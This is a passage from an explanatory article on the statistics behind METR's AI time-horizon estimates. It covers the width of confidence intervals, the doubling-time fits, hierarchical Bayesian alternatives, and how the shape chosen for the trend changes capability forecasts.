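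The confidence interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the horizon changes more with the slope when the slope is shallow. Suppose the short tasks establish that an agent succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks, and only the slope is uncertain.

| Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.8 hours |
| 0.57 | 12 hours |
| 0.44 | 37 hours |

The same change in slope lowers the horizon by 6 hours in one direction but raises it by 25 hours in the other. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so no task is long enough to test it.

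The additional long tasks in TH1.1 narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest agent of the time. Its estimated horizon was 289 minutes on TH1, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, and 320 minutes on TH1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement was less general than this example suggests. Dividing each upper limit by the lower limit gives a simple measure of width:

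| AI model in the agent | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.3 |

Adding long tasks did not make the horizon estimate more precise for GPT-4, which fails nearly all of them. GPT-5's estimate did not become more precise either, probably because its horizon rose by 55% and moved closer to the length of the longest tasks in the enlarged suite. For Opus 4.6, released soon after TH1.1, the ratio of the confidence interval's upper bound to its lower bound was back to 12.5.

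To keep up, METR would need many new task families. Halving the width of an interval on the logarithmic scale takes about four times as many relevant families, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. Long tasks are also the most expensive to write and time.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025, a critic writing online pointed out that the best agents' horizons had been between one and four hours throughout the year, and that TH1 had only 14 tasks of that length. The critic thought 14 tasks were far too few to support conclusions about how soon AI will transform the economy, or about which company or country is ahead. One or two more successes could raise an agent's horizon significantly.

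The count is a good reason to be cautious about single horizons, although an agent's curve also depends on its results on tasks of other lengths. Lewis found that the horizon doubles with about every six additional percentage points of tasks completed, which gives a rough idea of how much one task matters. In a suite of 170 tasks, going from no successes to six out of six on one task adds 0.6 points, which lengthens the horizon by about 7%. A task that is the only one in its family counts for more under METR's weights, and the same change lengthens the horizon by about 13%. Three such tasks would lengthen it by about 45%, more than enough to change the order of two leading agents.

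METR's intervals already reflect this problem, because a resample may contain few of the 14 tasks or several copies of the same one. But many people who cite the chart leave out the intervals. Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

Another participant in the discussion had tried a method that depends much less on tasks far shorter or longer than the horizon. It tests possible horizons one at a time: one minute, two minutes, three minutes and so on. At each length, a local linear regression estimates the agent's success rate from tasks of similar length. If the estimate is statistically compatible with 50%, that length stays in the agent's confidence set.

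For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of tasks near four hours and always gets the same result when it repeats a task. With ten unrelated tasks, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points. An actual rate of 50% is 1.4 standard errors away, so the set includes four hours. With 40 unrelated tasks, it would be 2.8 standard errors away, so the set would exclude four hours.

These sets were somewhat wider than METR's intervals because the logistic curve gains precision by using information from shorter and longer tasks. That added precision is justified only if the curve has the right shape. The local method gives no single best estimate, but when the middle of each set was plotted, the overall trend looked similar to METR's. A confidence set can have gaps if the agent's success rate dips and recovers as tasks get longer. It can have no upper end if the suite runs out of longer tasks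 before the success rate clearly falls below 50%. For an agent like Opus 4.6, a set with no upper end may describe the evidence better than an upper limit of 66 hours. The local test still has to treat related tasks as a group, or its sets will be too narrow.

A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve. Task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and agents' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate, so almost any reasonable curve gives horizons that grow exponentially. Another reply was that the evidence for exponential growth includes six years of earlier results and similar trends on other benchmarks, as well as the tasks near the current horizon.

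These replies are convincing about the long trend, because a 50% error in one horizon is small next to the roughly 3,000-fold increase between GPT-2 and o3. They do not justify comparisons between agents released a few weeks apart, where the result can depend on a handful of tasks.

### Errors outside the interval

Every resample draws only on tasks from the existing suite and uses the same curve formula and recorded human times. The table compares the uncertainty that the bootstrap measures with the other main sources of error for Opus 4.6, using Barry's estimates for the curve and the human times.

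| Source of error | In METR's interval? | Possible effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of similar tasks, and chance between runs | Yes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Choice of curve | No | Up to 35% shorter |
| Errors in human times | No | About 30% shorter, possibly 0% to 60% |
| Work unlike the suite | No | Could be very large |

A wider interval would not fully account for errors in the fitted curve or the human completion times, because these errors can shift most agents' estimated horizons in the same direction. Horizons could differ most on work unlike the tasks in the suite. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and resampling software tasks cannot show how an agent would do at legal work, for example.

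Horizons can differ greatly even within machine learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon idea to a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and computes intervals by bootstrapping over tasks.

| AI model | METR's TH1.1 suite | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) | 14.5 hours (8.6 to 24.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 37.7 hours (21.6 to 62.4) |

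GPT-5's two intervals do not overlap. The gap may come from differences in the tasks, the human times assigned to them, or how each benchmark runs and scores the models. Neither bootstrap accounts for any of these differences.

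## From horizons to a trend over release dates

METR's chart involves two fits. The first gives each agent a horizon. The second is a straight line through the logarithms of those horizons, plotted against release date, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### The two stages

The first stage is the logistic regression of the earlier sections, which METR runs for each agent alone. In the second stage, the horizon becomes the outcome:

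log₂ h_agent = a + b × release date + error

METR fits a and b by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. With logarithms to base 2, b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b.

Suppose four agents come out eight months apart, with horizons of 8 minutes, 32 minutes, 64 minutes and 8.5 hours. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons in minutes are 3, 5, 6 and 9. Least squares multiplies each logarithm by the agent's distance from the average release date, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared distances:

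b = (−12 × 3 − 4 × 5 + 4 × 6 + 12 × 9) / (144 + 16 + 16 + 144) = 76 / 320 = 0.2375

Horizons therefore double every 1 / 0.2375 ≈ 4.2 months. The oldest and newest agents each have three times as much influence on the slope as either of the middle two, because they are three times as far from the average date.

METR fits the line only to agents that were at the frontier when they came out. By METR's count, these were 17 of the 33 agents measured on TH1 and 11 of the 14 measured on TH1.1. This selection slightly favours agents whose horizons were overestimated. If two equally able agents appear together and their measured horizons have independent errors of about 0.7 doublings, the longer measured horizon will be about 30% too long on average. The same bias at every date would not affect the doubling time, but errors are now larger for the strongest agents, so the selection probably makes the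 line a little too steep.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR compared an exponential trend with a linear one, in which horizons gain the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR does not fit an S-shaped trend with a ceiling, because the early part of such a trend looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

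### Estimates of the doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months. The accompanying paper gives 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The table compares this estimate with those METR published in January 2026.

| Task suite | Agents released since | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, March 2025 paper | 2019 | 207 days | 166 to 240 |
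| TH1, with later agents | 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| TH1.1, with three early agents from TH1 | 2019 | 196 days | not given |
| TH1, with later agents | 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| TH1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| TH1, with later agents | 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| TH1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | not given |

The third row combines two suites because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than the TH1 points do.

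The estimated doubling time depends more on the start date than on the task suite. On TH1.1, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the estimate. Progress may have sped up, but estimates with later start dates also use fewer agents and a shorter period, so one unusual agent can change them more. Choosing the start date after seeing the chart can also make a bend in the trend look clearer than it is.

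The choice has large consequences for forecasts. If we start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, the three TH1.1 rates give the following:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 89 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. This is closest to the horizon projected from the middle rate, although Faisal's figure does not come from TH1.1.

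Cotra faced this choice when she made her forecasts for 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The expected horizon by then was about seven hours at the 196-day rate and about eight at the 131-day rate. Both values fall inside Opus 4.6's wide confidence interval, so we can't tell from this one agent which rate is right.

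### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Ordinary least squares gives every horizon equal weight, regardless of how precisely it was estimated. On the logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.6 is about twice as wide as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its error variance is more than four times as large. Opus 4.6 still has more influence on the fitted line than most agents because its release date is at the end of the range.

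An analyst could give uncertain horizons less weight. The weights should account for both the error in each estimate and the real differences between agents' horizons and the trend. If agents' true horizons typically lie half a doubling above or below the trend, Opus 4.6 should count about 40% as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If they all lay exactly on the trend, it would count less than a quarter as much.

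If errors in the horizons are unrelated to release date, they only make the slope of the trend less certain. Errors in human times flatten the success curve because human time is on its horizontal axis, where errors cause regression dilution. The trend's horizontal axis is release date, which is known almost exactly, so the trend is not flattened in this way.

The second stage also ignores the errors that agents share because they attempt the same tasks. An error common to every log horizon moves the line up or down without tilting it. In the formula for b, the distances from the average date add up to zero, so an amount added to every logarithm cancels out. An error confined to one agent does not cancel, as the four invented agents show:

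| Correction to the measured horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 months |
| Halve every horizon | 4.2 months |
| Halve the third agent's horizon | 4.4 months |
| Halve the newest agent's horizon | 5.0 months |
| Cut the newest agent's horizon by 20% | 4.4 months |

The last row is about the size of the slope-penalty correction that Barry reports. The penalty had shifted recent agents' 50% horizons more than earlier agents', which made progress look slightly faster.

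Changing the task suite steepened the trend more, because it shortened the horizons of early GPT-4 models and lengthened those of recent agents. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

A close fit to the line does not rule out such a tilt. If measured horizons become more exaggerated by a constant percentage each month, the points still lie on a straight line, but its slope is wrong. The usual standard error for b would not reveal the problem because it depends on the scatter around the line. A shared error doesn't affect the scatter or the doubling time either, but it shifts the forecast dates. If every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, agents will reach any given horizon one doubling time later than the chart predicts.

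METR's intervals for the doubling time come from the hierarchical bootstrap, so they include uncertainty from the first stage. Their correct width depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. Suppose each of the four invented horizons has a standard error of 0.7 doublings. The 95% interval for the doubling time then runs from 3.2 to 6.2 months if the errors are independent, and from 3.7 to 4.9 months if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who resampled the tasks separately for each agent and then fitted a line would lose this correlation and get too wide an interval. Preserving the correlation would require using the same resampled tasks for all agents each time.

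### One model for runs, tasks and dates

The alternative is to estimate everything at once, in a hierarchical model. The name refers to its levels: runs depend on agents and tasks, and these in turn vary around patterns that the model also estimates. A simple version has three equations:

log-odds of success = β × (θ_agent − b_task)

b_task = log t_task + ε_task

θ_agent = g₀ + g₁ × release date + u_agent

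The first two equations are the shared-slope model with a random term for difficulty. The third models each agent's ability as a trend over release dates plus u, the agent's distance above or below that trend. Both ε and u come from normal distributions with mean zero, and their spreads are estimated from the data. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is log 2 / g₁.

The trend fit accounts for the uncertainty in each agent's horizon, so an agent with ambiguous results has less influence on g₁.

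A joint fit also makes better use of incomplete results. Suppose an agent has attempted only half of the suite, and that half happens to contain the harder tasks. When METR fits that agent alone, its estimated horizon comes out too short. The joint model also uses other agents' results to estimate how hard those tasks are, which partly corrects the error. This could help with older AI models that are no longer available for testing.

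The analyst could add a fourth equation for the human times:

log recorded time = log t_task + measurement error

The true time t_task would then be another unknown, and the spread of the measurement error would depend on how many people completed the task. The uncertainty in the doubling time would then include uncertainty about how long the longest tasks take people.

### Moss's four trends

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted a joint model to the TH1.1 data, in which the newest AI model was GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The joint model has the random difficulties and task slopes described in earlier sections, and each agent's ability varies around a trend over release dates.

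The model is Bayesian. It combines the data with a prior, the probability distribution assigned to each unknown before seeing the data, to produce a posterior distribution. Moss used the program Stan to draw thousands of samples from the posterior. Each sample contains a full set of abilities, difficulties and trend values, so he could calculate a doubling time or a forecast date from each one and see how much the results varied.

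With a straight-line trend, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's estimate of 131 days is also 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months. Fitting the trend in one stage instead of two therefore made almost no difference to the recent trend.

Moss then kept the rest of the model and changed only the shape of the trend in ability:

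| Trend | Parameters | What happens to horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Exponential growth, with a constant doubling time |
| Quadratic | 3 | Doubling times get shorter |
| Power law | 3 | Doubling times can get shorter or longer |
| Saturating | 4 | Growth slows and approaches a ceiling |

He compared them with a leave-one-out score, which is the sum of the log probabilities a model assigns to each result when fitted without that result. The four scores were within about 6 points of one another, and the Brier score was 0.067 for all four models.

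The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average dates at which each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI could take over coding.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
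| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval is conditional on its trend being correct, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which shape to use. If the linear and quadratic trends are equally likely, the average date for the 125-year horizon is about spring 2031, with an interval that covers most of both trends' intervals.

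The near tie in the scores is weak evidence because the test hardly depends on the trend. Removing one result leaves hundreds from the same agent, enough to estimate its ability well. If the trend is wrong at that agent's release date, the agent's deviation u compensates for the error. A more demanding test would remove the newest agents altogether and forecast their results from the trend, but with so few agents, even that might not settle the question.

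The power law allows for growth slower than exponential, but its estimated exponent did not support that. The saturating trend still fitted about as well as the others, which is consistent with this result because growth can remain exponential or faster until shortly before it levels off. Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was nearly the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

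Thomas Kwa of METR replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 should help distinguish the trends. He expected the linear trend and a power law slightly faster than exponential to fit best over the whole period. But when Moss added the older data, the leave-one-out scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The agents from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet create a visible kink in the data, and none of Moss's smooth curves fits it well. Moss considered a line with a break around the release of OpenAI's o1 but did not try one, partly because the calculations take a long time.

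A theoretical argument also supports faster growth. An AI that could do every task people can do would have no finite horizon, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such an AI existed. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the assumption about how quickly growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

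The forecasts therefore depend heavily on the priors. Moss let AI coding tools choose them, judged them reasonable, and did not test how much other choices would change the results. The priors probably have little effect on the estimates of current abilities, because there is so much data on each agent, but they could considerably affect the curvature of a quadratic trend, which must be estimated from only a few years of releases. His intervals, like METR's, are too narrow because they don't account for errors in the human times.

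### The pull towards the trend

A joint model estimates an agent's ability partly from its results and partly from its release date. To a good approximation, the estimated log horizon is

k × (estimate from the agent's own runs) + (1 − k) × (value on the trend)

with k = ω² / (ω² + s²)

Here ω is the typical distance of agents from the trend, and s is the standard error of the agent's own estimate. When the agent's results are precise, k is close to 1 and the release date hardly affects the estimate. k shrinks as the results become less certain, until the trend largely determines the estimate.

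Suppose agents' horizons typically lie half a doubling from the trend, and the trend predicts four hours for a new agent whose own runs give 12 hours. The joint estimate is 7.4 hours if the agent's results are as precise as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 5.1 hours if they are as uncertain as Opus 4.6's.

This adjustment is often sensible. When an agent's noisy measurement is far above those of similar agents, part of the gap is probably luck, and pulling every estimate towards the trend reduces the average error. But it relies on the trend having the right shape. An agent that was the first sign of faster growth would look like one that had been lucky. The pull is strongest for the agents with the least certain results, which are now the most capable ones.

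Two agents with identical results can get different horizons if their release dates differ. Suppose a second agent has the same runs as the uncertain one but comes out nearly nine months later, when the trend has reached 16 hours. Its joint estimate is 15 hours, compared with 5.1 hours for the first. This might be reasonable in a forecast, where the release date is useful information, but it would be a strange way to score a test.

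For the same reason, joint estimates aren't an independent check on the trend. They lie closer to the trend line than the original horizons did because the model pulls them toward it. If the model assumed a quadratic trend, it would pull estimates from the same runs toward a curve instead. A fair check has to estimate each agent's horizon from its results without using its release date, or predict the results of agents that were not used to estimate the trend.

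### Keeping release dates out of the fit

METR's two-stage method has the advantage that the first stage estimates horizons without using release dates. The points on the chart could therefore have formed a curve, a line with a kink, or a scatter with no trend, and fitting a straight line afterwards does not move them.

An analyst can keep this independence and still share information about tasks. In their Model 2, Nguyen and Fithian estimate task difficulties from all agents together, but they let each agent's ability vary freely instead of assuming a trend. They use release dates only to plot the results. If an agent does far better than its predecessors, the model does not pull its estimated ability back towards theirs. Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth on the chart as entirely empirical and do not dispute it.

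The abilities estimated in Model 2 also provide a check on the two-stage trend. They match METR's log horizons so closely that they rise along nearly the same line over release dates, even though Model 2 has no trend equation that could produce the growth.

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* also leaves release dates out of the first stage. Using isotonic success curves, Gulyas finds that 80% horizons double every 111 to 121 days. The average task length implied by each agent's whole curve doubles about every 130 days, and a straight-line trend over release dates explains 92% of its variation.

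| Approach | Shares task difficulties between agents? | Uses dates to estimate ability? | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, TH1.1 since 2023 | No | No | 131 days |
| Gulyas, average over the whole curve | No | No | about 130 days |
| Nguyen and Fithian, Model 2 | Yes | No | not given |
| Moss, linear trend | Yes | Yes | about 131 days |

The three doubling times agree, which suggests that neither the logistic curve nor the pull towards the trend produces the recent growth. However, all three estimates use METR's tasks and many of the same runs, so they are not independent. An error in the human times that grew with task length could affect them all. Liu and colleagues used a wider set of benchmarks and got a longer doubling time of about six months.

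METR's November 2026 update includes another statistical model, called MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its method in a separate appendix from the time horizon diagnostics. An MCI score can be independent evidence about the trend only if its calculation doesn't use the agent's release date.

The analyst can also track the success rate at a fixed task length instead of the horizon. With a shared slope of 0.84, each doubling of the horizon adds 0.58 to the log-odds of success on every task. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and a frontier agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, the frontier agent a year later would succeed at 84% of them. Nguyen and Fithian plot such curves for several task lengths. These curves are harder to summarize than a doubling time, but they show which task lengths the progress comes from and don't require extending the success curve beyond the longest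 task.
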